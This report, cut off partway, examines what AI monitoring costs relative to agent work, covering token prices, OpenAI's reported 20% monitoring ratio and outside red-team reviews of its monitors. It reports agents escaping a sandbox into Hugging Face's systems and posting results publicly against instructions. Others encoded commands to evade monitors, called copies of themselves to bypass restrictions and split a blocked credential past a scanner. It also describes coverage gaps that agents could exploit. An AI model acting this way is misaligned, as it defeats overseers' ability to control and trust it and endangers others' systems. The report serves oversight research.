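# Will monitoring AI outputs get cheaper faster than generating them?

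## What is the monitoring ratio, and why does it matter?

AI developers increasingly use AI systems to check what other AI systems write and do. A coding agent may work for hours on a company's software, and a second model then reads the record of that work for signs of stolen data, sabotage or carelessness. The monitoring ratio is the cost of the checking divided by the cost of the work being checked. A developer who spends $100 running an agent and $20 checking it has a monitoring ratio of 20%.

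The ratio matters because developers have limited money and chips. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a paper on governing work that people delegate to AI, treats review as a scarce resource, since a code reviewer who keeps rechecking a reliable module has less time for a fragile one. Automated review has the same problem. Suppose a developer will spend ten cents on monitoring for every dollar it spends on agents. If thoroughly checking a dollar's worth of work costs twenty cents, the developer can check half of it. If the cost of that check falls to five cents and the work still costs a dollar, the developer can check everything and have five cents left for a closer look. But if the cost of the work also falls to 25 cents, the monitoring budget shrinks to 2.5 cents, and the developer can again check only half. When monitoring gets a fixed share of spending, the developer can check more of the work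 only if checking gets cheaper relative to generating.

AI agents already produce a lot of work to check. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and its researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. At a ratio of 20%, monitoring the latter's agents would cost more than $1,400 a day.

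### Reading, writing and their prices

Language models handle text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Developers usually charge separately for the input tokens a model reads and the output tokens it writes. Running a trained model is called inference. The policy model is the AI model that does the work, and a monitor is any automated system that checks it. Monitors range from tiny classifiers to frontier models, which are the most capable models available.

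Many policy models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone. The chain of thought also adds tokens for the policy model to write and the monitor to read.

Language models cost more per token to run when writing than when reading. When a model reads a document, the chips can process its tokens in parallel because they are all already there. When it writes, it has to produce tokens in sequence because each depends on the ones before it, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, built a mathematical model of these delays for the research organisation Epoch. For Llama 3 70B, an open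 model from Meta, it implied that chips reach about 17% of their top speed while writing. Erdil expected 50% or more while reading, so input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens.

Posted prices in late 2026 show a wider gap between input and output. OpenAI charges five times as much for output as for input on all three of its main GPT-6 models, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same ratio for the company's current models. Because a monitor mostly reads while a policy model mostly writes, checking can cost much less than generating even when the same model does both.

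### A worked example

In this example, a frontier model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. These prices are illustrative, though Anthropic still lists similar ones for some older models. An agent running on the model writes 100,000 tokens, including its chain of thought, which costs $2.50.

Now the same model acts as the monitor. It reads the 100,000 tokens once, for $0.50, and writes a verdict of 2,000 tokens, for $0.05. The check costs $0.55, so the monitoring ratio is 22%. Reading makes up nearly all of the cost. Even a one-word verdict would leave the ratio at about 20%, which is the input price divided by the output price.

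A smaller monitor priced at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens would read and write the same number of tokens for $0.11. Both prices are a fifth of the larger monitor's, so the ratio also falls to a fifth of the earlier figure, or 4.4%.

The example leaves out what the agent reads (instructions, files and tool results), which would add to the cost of the work and lower the ratio. It also assumes the monitor reads everything once. A monitor that rereads the whole record after each new step can cost far more.

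The price gap between large and small models is much wider among the newest ones. At Anthropic's list prices, an agent running on Claude Fable 5.2, the most expensive current model, would write those 100,000 tokens for $4.00. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest, could check them for about five and a half cents, or 1.4% of the cost of writing them. Haiku costs one-fifth as much for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so a developer who split the record into two parts would pay about 0.3%. These figures cover only price, not whether Haiku would catch enough problems.

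### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

People who say that monitoring is getting cheaper may mean that the monitoring ratio, the total cost of monitoring, or the cost of one check at a fixed quality is falling. One of these can fall while another rises.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on agents and $20 million on monitoring them one year, then $500 million and $50 million the next. Its monitoring bill has grown to 2.5 times its original size, but the ratio of monitoring spending to agent spending has fallen from 20% to 10%. The bill alone would make monitoring look like a heavier burden, even though the developer now spends half as much on it for each dollar spent on agents.

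The price of one check can also fall without changing the ratio. If a check of a given quality halves in price and the developer responds by running twice as many, the bill and the ratio stay the same, but the developer gets twice as much checking. A flat ratio is therefore weak evidence that oversight has not changed, and a falling one could mean that the developer has started checking less.

The ratio also omits the cost of human review if it counts only AI costs. When a monitor raises an alarm, a person may have to investigate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) models its tests on earlier research in which people could review only 2% of an agent's runs. A cheap monitor that raises many false alarms can quickly use up that allowance, and token prices don't include the reviewers' salaries.

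### Why computing and money give different ratios

The 22% in the worked example is the monitor's cost as a share of the agent's, but the monitor does slightly more computation than the agent. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter (parameters are the numbers it learned in training) for every token it reads or writes. The monitor processes 102,000 tokens and the agent 100,000, so the ratio of computation is 102%, ignoring some extra work that grows with the length of the text.

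A third way to measure the ratio is in chip time. Erdil estimates that chips work three to five times less efficiently when writing than when reading, so reading 100,000 tokens takes as much chip time as writing 20,000 to 33,000. Adding the verdict brings the ratio to between 22% and 35%, close to the ratio in money because prices roughly follow chip time. Even a ratio "in computing" therefore needs a label specifying which measure of computing it uses. For instance, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, which is not directly comparable with the 22% in the example.

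Prices also depend on how soon the customer needs the answer. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait and, on some models, double for output up to two and a half times as fast. In the worked example, a monitor that could wait would lower the ratio to 11%. A monitor that had to approve each action before it happened might need the fast service, which would raise the ratio to 44%. The model performs the same number of operations in both cases.

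OpenAI does not charge for certain automatic safety checks in Codex, its coding product, when customers sign in with a ChatGPT account. These checks add nothing to those customers' monitoring ratio when it is measured in money, but they still use OpenAI's chips. Measuring the ratio in money suits a company that buys AI at list prices. Computing is the better measure for a developer running its own models on a limited stock of chips, because every chip that runs a monitor is unavailable for other work.

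### Oversight depth as a quantity

Researchers often describe overseeing advanced AI as a problem of ability. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform humans at most of the skills a task requires. In this view, overseers need a technique for judging AI work that they cannot understand.

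The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, accepts that this case exists but thinks another is more central. In that case, AI systems take many actions, and people could understand almost any one of them with enough investigation but can't investigate them all that thoroughly. A developer must therefore set a budget per action, which determines how subtle a problem it can detect. Scalable oversight then aims to provide better checks for the same cost, or the same checks for less.

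A commenter on the post gave the example of an AI that fixes a bug and submits the new code for approval. A reviewer has to judge whether the code is good and whether it adds a security hole, which may require understanding the surrounding software, the tests the AI wrote and the steps it took. A competent programmer can do this, but it takes time, and the next submission is already waiting.

Shlegeris has another reason to expect this case to dominate. He thinks much of the risk comes from early transformative models that are not far ahead of humans. He finds it implausible that a developer would miss a dangerous action by such a model after spending its entire project budget examining that action, but quite plausible that the developer would miss it in the few minutes of review that a normal budget allows.

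The argument has limits. Shlegeris concedes that some actions could be so subtle that checking them would cost more than the whole project, which would make checking them impossible in practice. Spending more on a weak overseer may also stop helping as the gap in ability widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models oversight as a game between players of unequal ability, in which the chance of success depends on how capable each side is. If the gap is wide enough, extra minutes or tokens may help very little. Treating oversight as a quantity is most convincing where the overseer could do the job given enough time, which is probably true of much of the code that agents write today.

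Oversight depth is how thoroughly a monitor checks each output. It covers how capable the monitor is, how much it reads, how long it reasons and how often it checks. Pramod and colleagues give a formula for the monetary cost of most of this. The cost is the total number of tokens the monitor reads across all its checks times the input price, plus the number of tokens it writes times the output price. Some developers average several verdicts, which multiplies the writing cost by the number of verdicts.

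Applied to the worked example, the formula gives these ratios:

| Monitor | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, one verdict | 100,000 | 2,000 | $0.11 | 4.4% |
| Small model, ten times the writing | 100,000 | 20,000 | $0.20 | 8% |
| Frontier model, one verdict | 100,000 | 2,000 | $0.55 | 22% |
| Frontier model, average of five verdicts | 100,000 | 10,000 | $0.75 | 30% |
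| Frontier model, ten times the writing | 100,000 | 20,000 | $1.00 | 40% |
| Frontier model, a hundred times the writing | 100,000 | 200,000 | $5.50 | 220% |

The last two rows are more plausible than they look. According to Pramod and colleagues, a monitor writes 10 to 100 times as much when it reasons before giving its verdict. Their monitors' verdicts may well be shorter than the 2,000 tokens assumed here, in which case the increase would matter less.

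Measured ratios vary even more. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, compared two ways of checking four fairly small agents before each action. One was a language model that read the history and the agent's reasoning, about 4,000 tokens per action. It needed between 4 and 64 times as much arithmetic as the agent's own turn. Most of that spread came from the agents, because the most demanding agent used about 19 times as much arithmetic per turn as the least demanding, while the monitor used nearly the same amount for every action. The other check was a simple calculation on the agent's internal activity, which needed about a hundred-millionth of the arithmetic of the agent's turn.

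The two checks were about equally good at picking out unauthorised actions just before they happened, both scoring about 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison favours the cheap check somewhat, because Fayyazi and colleagues fitted it to labelled examples from the same kinds of task but gave the language model none. Still, the result suggests that a monitor's cost is not a reliable guide to its quality. Spending more on a given monitor may well improve it, but a different kind can sometimes do the same job for almost nothing.

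### How the ratio changes from year to year

The monitoring bill is the amount of work, times the share of it that the developer checks, times the depth of each check, times the price of monitoring. The policy bill is the amount of work times the price of the policy model. Dividing one by the other removes the amount of work, which leaves a rule for how the ratio moves:

**New ratio = old ratio × (change in monitor price × change in coverage × change in depth) ÷ (change in policy price)**

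Each change is a multiplier, so a price that halves enters as 0.5. Coverage is the share of the given workload that the developer checks. The monitor price is the price of a check of fixed quality, so switching to a more capable monitor counts as greater depth, not as a higher price. The policy price is what the developer pays per token for the model it actually uses.

If the monitor price and the policy price both halve and nothing else changes, a ratio of 22% stays at 22%, so we can infer little about the ratio from a general fall in AI prices, however steep. If the monitor price instead falls to a quarter of its current level while the policy price halves, the ratio drops to 11%.

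Developers may increase coverage and depth when monitoring gets cheaper. Suppose a developer checks half of its work, at a ratio of 11%. Over a year, the monitor price falls to a quarter of its starting level and the policy price halves. The developer uses the savings to check all of its work and make each check 50% deeper. The multiplier is 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1.5, so the ratio rises to 16.5%. The developer now spends a larger share on monitoring, even though a check of the same quality costs a quarter of what it did.

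The ratio can also fall without any progress in monitoring. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol and $50 for the more capable GPT-6 Astra. If a developer moved its agents from Sol to Astra and kept the same monitor checking the same number of tokens, its ratio would fall by about four fifths. The developer would spend as much on monitoring as before, even though Astra is probably harder to check.

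## How much do developers spend on monitoring today?

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI published an estimate that its monitoring ratio is roughly 20%, meaning its monitors use about 20 units of inference computing for every 100 used by the work they monitor. It said the ratio varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads, but did not specify whether it was counting operations or chip time.

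Two events had pushed OpenAI to expand its monitoring. In July, models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it meant to release. It did not restart its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The 20% estimate therefore comes from a time when many workloads were still on hold, so the mix of work behind it may have been unusual.

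### How OpenAI's monitoring works

The system first checks every token the model generates with activation probes, which are cheap, very small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. It passes only suspicious cases to a series of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and more expensive to run than the one before. The investigators examine the agent's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

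In August, OpenAI promised more detail, and it followed up on 29 October. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the automated part into four layers: the probes, a model that reviews the work, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation. (Misalignment is behaviour that goes against what a model's developer intended.) Staff get involved after these four layers.

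OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. If the system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the first flag, even if OpenAI meets both targets.

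OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that took about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox. It then posted its results to a public code repository, although its instructions were to share them only on Slack. Faster checks would give agents less time to do things like this, but they would probably raise the monitoring ratio.

For now, OpenAI pays to monitor its own research. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said that the 20% figure reflects internal research and that the company will not pass the cost on to customers. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced similar monitoring for customers' use of Astra-class models. This monitor can stop a task automatically, and ChatGPT or Codex users may have to review the action before the agent continues. The spokesperson's statement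 was about research, so it does not establish who will pay to monitor customers' agents.

### How the system changed during 2026

OpenAI had described a simpler arrangement in March. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, was checking the company's internal coding agents. It read everything an agent had seen and done, including the chain of thought. Other monitors, some of them older models, checked the same runs. OpenAI said this covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups. Serious cases reached a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

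The monitor found agents encoding commands to get around other monitors, calling copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. IT Brief UK reported that the monitor checked tens of millions of runs over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for problems such as coherent scheming.

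That is at most one moderate alert per 10,000 runs, or about seven a day. Even if each alert took an employee several hours, that time would have cost much less than having a frontier model read tens of millions of transcripts. Computing probably made up nearly all of the March system's cost.

That system's ratio may well have been above 20%. In the earlier worked example, a single check by a monitor as expensive as the agent came to 22%, and OpenAI was running several monitors. But that example left out what the agent reads, and coding agents read a lot.

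By July, OpenAI had added a monitor that follows a long run as a whole and can pause it. In OpenAI's example of why this was necessary, a scanner had blocked an agent from using an access credential, so the agent split the credential into two fragments and reassembled them at the last moment. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI later replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad actions. The company judged the ones they missed to be minor.

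The August system widened the scope of OpenAI's monitoring. Previously, OpenAI focused on internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor all training and inference involving tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. It then extended monitoring to customers' use of Astra-class models.

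Monitoring has continued since the end of the emergency that prompted the expansion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists close monitoring among the company's standard safeguards for internal use, and its *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, also covers monitoring during training. But the 20% estimate predates the extension to customers, whose workloads may cost more or less to check than research does.

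### How much of the work the monitors saw

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August to test its internal monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) focuses on what fraction of the agents' inference OpenAI was monitoring and whether agents could disable or subvert the system. The findings cover the system as it stood on and before 21 July, not the August expansion.

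Estimates of how much of OpenAI's agent traffic is covered by monitoring depend heavily on which work is counted. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that between 75% and 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. Among internal Codex agents, the figure was 99.2%, close to the 99.9% OpenAI announced in March, although the company and the evaluators may have counted traffic differently.

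The monitor missed about 10% of eligible Codex traffic from May to July because it skipped events in which an agent condensed its earlier work to make room in its memory. Since 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible, the monitor saw about 89% of the total. During the same period, it ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could have delayed a check indefinitely by continuing to act. The evaluators could not establish whether any agent had done so.

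OpenAI staff had noticed the skipped events before the review and fixed the problem during it. The company told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not assessed that claim.

Gaps like these also make monitoring look cheaper than it would be with full coverage, by about a tenth in this case.

Constantin reports that the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning when the review began, but OpenAI described frontier reinforcement learning runs as a focus of its earlier monitoring. They may be describing different systems, since the review dealt specifically with the internal misalignment monitor. Either way, much of the monitoring behind the 20% estimate was new in August.

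### From 20% of monitored work to a company-wide cost

The 20% is relative to the computing used by the monitored workloads, so monitoring takes a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) correctly relates the overhead to those workloads but then describes dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to it. A cluster that ran nothing but monitored inference would use 20 units on monitoring for every 100 on the work, or one sixth of the total. The share would be smaller in most clusters because they also do things that the monitors do not cover.

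To find the company-wide overhead, multiply the ratio by the share of the company's computing that goes to monitored inference:

**Company-wide overhead = share of computing monitored × monitoring ratio**

If 40% of a developer's computing were monitored at a ratio of 20%, the overhead would be 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. A developer that had been using 100,000 chips would need another 8,000 for monitoring. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not disclosed what share of its total computing it was monitoring, so its actual overhead could be well above or below 8%. This table gives the overhead for several combinations:

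| Share of computing monitored | Ratio of 10% | Ratio of 20% | Ratio of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 40% | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| 80% | 8% | 16% | 32% |

The outside review's estimate of 75% to 94% can't supply the missing figure, because it is a share of only the agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models. It leaves out the company's other uses of its chips, such as serving ordinary chats and training new models.

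Training complicates the calculation further, because a reinforcement learning run uses part of its computing to generate attempts at tasks and the rest to update the model based on the results. OpenAI's percentage applies only to inference, which is the generating part. If generation took half of a run's computing, monitoring at a 20% ratio would add 10% to the run's total computing.

### What the 20% buys

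OpenAI's estimate combines every stage of the cascade, so very different systems could have the same total. One developer might have a model review every run, at a fifth of the cost of generating it. Another might use nearly free probes to pick out 2% of runs, then investigate each of those at ten times the cost of generating it. Both would have a ratio of 20%. If better probes halved the number of false alarms, the second developer could save close to half of its monitoring bill, while the first would save almost nothing. Cheaper reading would help both. It is hard to predict how quickly OpenAI's ratio could fall without knowing how the company divides its spending among the stages.

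The deepest checks can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's separate investigation of the Hugging Face incident used roughly $400,000 of AI for analysis, at the prices outside customers pay. The agents involved had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and some 1.2 million file fragments on a message board. METR's small team used AI to analyse them, and OpenAI had to raise the team's limit from 40 million tokens per minute to 400 million.

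If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, which is only a guess, reading them all once at $5 per million tokens would cost $13,000. METR spent about 30 times that, though some of the money went on the file fragments and on writing up the analysis. An investigator also has to go back over the same records with new questions and check earlier answers, which can cost far more than reading them once. No developer would do this for every run, so the total depends heavily on the share of runs that reach the costly stages.

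The 20% figure also doesn't measure how many problems the monitoring catches. OpenAI gave no detection rate with its August estimate. In March it reported that its monitor had flagged everything employees noticed independently, along with other incidents. This is a fairly easy test, since an agent that was hiding something well would probably hide it from employees too.

Developers can get a better idea by testing monitors on simulated attacks, which are transcripts built to contain harmful actions. Both OpenAI and Anthropic do this. The results depend on whether the attacks resemble what a real agent would try, and the outside review suggests that some attacks could get past the monitor. Constantin reports that one flaw would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitor. Paying for a more careful reading of the remaining record would have done little to reveal them.

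### Monitoring at other developers

Anthropic also monitors its internal agents. METR (2026) describes a three-week exercise in which David Rein, who later took part in the OpenAI review, looked for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. METR concluded that none severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes many of these systems. The exercise is evidence about whether agents could evade the monitors, but not about the monitoring ratio.

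Anthropic has another monitor in auto mode, which decides whether a coding agent's next action may go ahead. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which the safety lab attacked the feature. The cost of this kind of check would not be directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, because the monitor has to judge actions one at a time while the agent waits, whereas OpenAI's internal investigators can look into a run afterward. Anthropic also has misuse classifiers, which instead look for dangerous requests from users.

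In August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause training as OpenAI had. According to The Next Web, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that work on its most capable models could continue as long as its safeguards held. That position doesn't reveal how much Anthropic spends on monitoring, since a developer could take it with a monitoring ratio of 5% or 50%. OpenAI's estimate is not an industry average, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind may spend a different share.

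## How fast are AI prices falling, and does that change the ratio?

Two prices affect the monitoring ratio. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price for a given level of performance, and it has been falling by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. The frontier price is the price of the most capable models on sale, and it has gone up as well as down. Anthropic, for instance, charges more per token for its top model in December 2026 than it did a year earlier. Falling prices lower the ratio only if the monitor's price falls faster than the policy model's.

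### The price of a fixed level of ability

In 2025, Epoch AI chose scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks. For each score, it tracked the cheapest model that could match it and fitted a trend to the price per million tokens, blending input and output prices.

One of these benchmarks is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 scored 33% on it in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. A year later, Claude 3 Haiku matched that score for 50 cents. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored 53% for 12 cents. By Epoch's trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold per year.

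Across all the benchmarks and scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year. The slowest fall was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a test of writing short programs. The fastest was for matching GPT-4o on the science questions, based on only four models released over seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in those months, and 900-fold is what the yearly rate would be if that pace had continued for a full year. Epoch cautioned that the fastest drops were also the most recent and might not persist.

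These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain notes that they don't account for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. He also thinks they are unusually vulnerable to contamination, where a model does well because it saw the test questions in training.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) deals with the first problem by calculating the cost of running a whole test. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, taken from archived copies of a price comparison site. A model with a low price per token therefore doesn't look cheap if it writes ten times as much. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models.

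The MIT team then fitted this equation for each test:

**log(cost of running the test) = a + b × score + c × time**

Here *c* gives the yearly change in cost for a given score. (The team also rescaled the scores, because gaining a point is harder near 100% than near 50%.) For their main results, they left out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a customer would have little reason to buy it. This table gives the factor by which costs fell each year:

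| Test | All models | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models | Open-weight, adjusted for cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | no estimate | no estimate |

Of these tasks, fixing software bugs is the closest to what coding agents do, but its estimate is the weakest. It is based on 13 prices, and the data can't rule out a factor of 1 or below, which would mean that costs stayed the same or rose.

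The last two columns separate the causes. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so companies that sell access to one can't charge much more than it costs them to run it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore took the price trend for these models as a sign of technical progress, and attributed the faster fall across all models partly to growing competition. They then divided out the falling price of chips and called the remaining improvement, about threefold per year, algorithmic progress. This covers better training data, more efficient model designs and distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs.

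The adjustment for chips is rough. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing fell by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.43. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which reuses their results, puts the hardware gain at about 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 instead would raise the algorithmic estimate for science questions from 3.2 to 3.5, a small change given its 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

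The effect of falling prices on the ratio depends on why they fall. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of running both the monitor and the policy model. Distillation can reduce only the monitor's cost, if a small model learns to make judgements that used to need a large one while the policy model is still the largest available.

Prices also fell much faster at high levels of performance than at low ones. When the MIT team grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, prices fell 31-fold a year in the top group but only 1.7-fold in the bottom group. A developer whose monitor needs only modest ability may therefore already pay very little, but the price may fall slowly from now on. At 1.7-fold a year, a price takes about 16 months to halve.

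### What the most capable models cost

OpenAI's prices for its leading general-purpose models fell steeply until 2025 and then rose. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens, and the last column gives the input price as a share of the output price.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Input ÷ output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 | $60 | 50% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | $30 | 33% |
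| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 | $15 | 33% |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | $2 | $8 | 25% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 | 12.5% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 | 17% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | 17% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | 20% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 20% |

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) traces input prices from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches New Coding-Focused GPT-4.1 Models* (2025) gives GPT-4.1's input and output prices. The tracking site UsagePricing lists prices for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and Brave New Coin reported the price of GPT-5.5. The Astra prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

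The pattern depends on which models count as the frontier. OpenAI has often sold a more expensive version alongside its main model, such as GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost $30 for input and $180 for output. It lists Astra as GPT-6 Pro and Sol, priced at $2 for input and $10 for output, as plain GPT-6. Astra was much cheaper than GPT-5.5 Pro but much more expensive than GPT-5.5, while Sol was cheaper than both. Moving agents from GPT-5.5 to Astra would therefore have the opposite effect on the ratio from moving them to Sol.

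Anthropic's top price held steady, fell, partly recovered, and then fell again. Claude 3 Opus cost $15 for input and $75 for output in March 2024, and Opus 4.1 still cost the same in October 2025. The following month, Anthropic cut those prices to $5 and $25 with Opus 4.5. It doubled them to $10 and $50 with Fable 5 and kept them there for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces a reduction to $8 and $40.

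Du's statistical analysis also found no clear trend in flagship prices. Time explained only about 3% of their variation, while prices of the cheapest group of models halved every 1.1 years. But Du grouped models by price and counted only those with input prices above $5 as flagships. A leading model that became cheaper than that, as GPT-4.1 did, dropped out of the group, which would tend to hide a fall in prices. The dated prices are better evidence, and they show large moves in both directions.

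The last column of the table is roughly the ratio when a model checks another copy of itself. A developer that always used OpenAI's leading model for both generating and monitoring would have seen its ratio fall from 50% with GPT-4 to 12.5% with GPT-5 two and a half years later, then rise to 20% with Astra. These changes would have happened even if the developer kept monitoring in the same way.

### The gap between large and small models

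A developer can also use a small model to check a large one. Anthropic charges 80 times as much for Fable 5.2 as for Haiku 5.5, or 16 times as much if the prompt to Haiku is longer than 100,000 tokens. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6 Astra at five times the price of GPT-6.1 Sol and 100 times the price of GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the three.

Some of these gaps have narrowed. In March 2024, Anthropic's largest model cost 60 times as much as its smallest. Tech.co's *Anthropic’s New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already* (2024) reported that in November the company quadrupled the price of its smallest model to $1 for input and $5 for output, citing the new version's greater intelligence. This reduced the gap to 15-fold. By the end of 2025, the largest model, Opus 4.5, cost five times as much as the smallest, Haiku 4.5.

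In the earlier worked example, the monitor reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000. If Anthropic's smallest model had monitored its largest, the ratio would have been about 0.4% in early 2024, 4.4% in late 2025 and 0.3% now. These ratios correspond to very different levels of oversight, because the small models improved a great deal over that time. Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in late 2025, was far more capable than Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest in early 2024, and would presumably have caught more.

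A price cut for the policy model raises the ratio if the monitor's price stays the same. GPT-6.2 Astra is 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, but Sol still costs $2 and $10. A developer using Sol to check Astra would therefore have seen the ratio rise from 4.4% to 5.5% when it moved to the newer models.

### Cost per token and cost per task

The price per token is a good guide to the cost of reading a given text, but it doesn't reliably show what a task will cost, because models differ in how much they write to complete one. According to CloudZero, when OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task.

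The amount of text in a token varies between models. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* reports, citing Anthropic, that newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than older ones. A new model with the same list price as an old one can therefore cost about 30% more to read the same document. Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens is equivalent to about $52 per million of the older, larger tokens.

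Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even though prices per token were generally falling, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. In their example, the price per token falls tenfold but a small improvement in the score takes 100 times as much computing, so the total cost rises tenfold. The range is rough because it comes from only five to seven record-setting models per test, and it may not describe late 2026 because the data stop in November 2025.

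Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same result. Denain gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. OpenAI also trained Astra to complete tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. eesel AI reports that Claude Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on a coding benchmark at half the cost per task.

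If an agent writes ten times as many tokens to finish a task, it costs ten times as much to run, and a monitor that reads everything has ten times as much to read. The total bill rises, but the ratio of monitoring cost to generation cost barely changes. The ratio would fall if the monitor read only the final result, because the extra reasoning would add only to the agent's cost. Oversight would be less thorough, though, because the monitor would ignore the reasoning.

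### Do falling prices make up for longer reasoning?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and Denain disagree about how lasting the cost of longer reasoning will be.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord used a chart that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model use 100 times as much computing to answer raised its score on a maths exam from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, Ord calculated, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much training.

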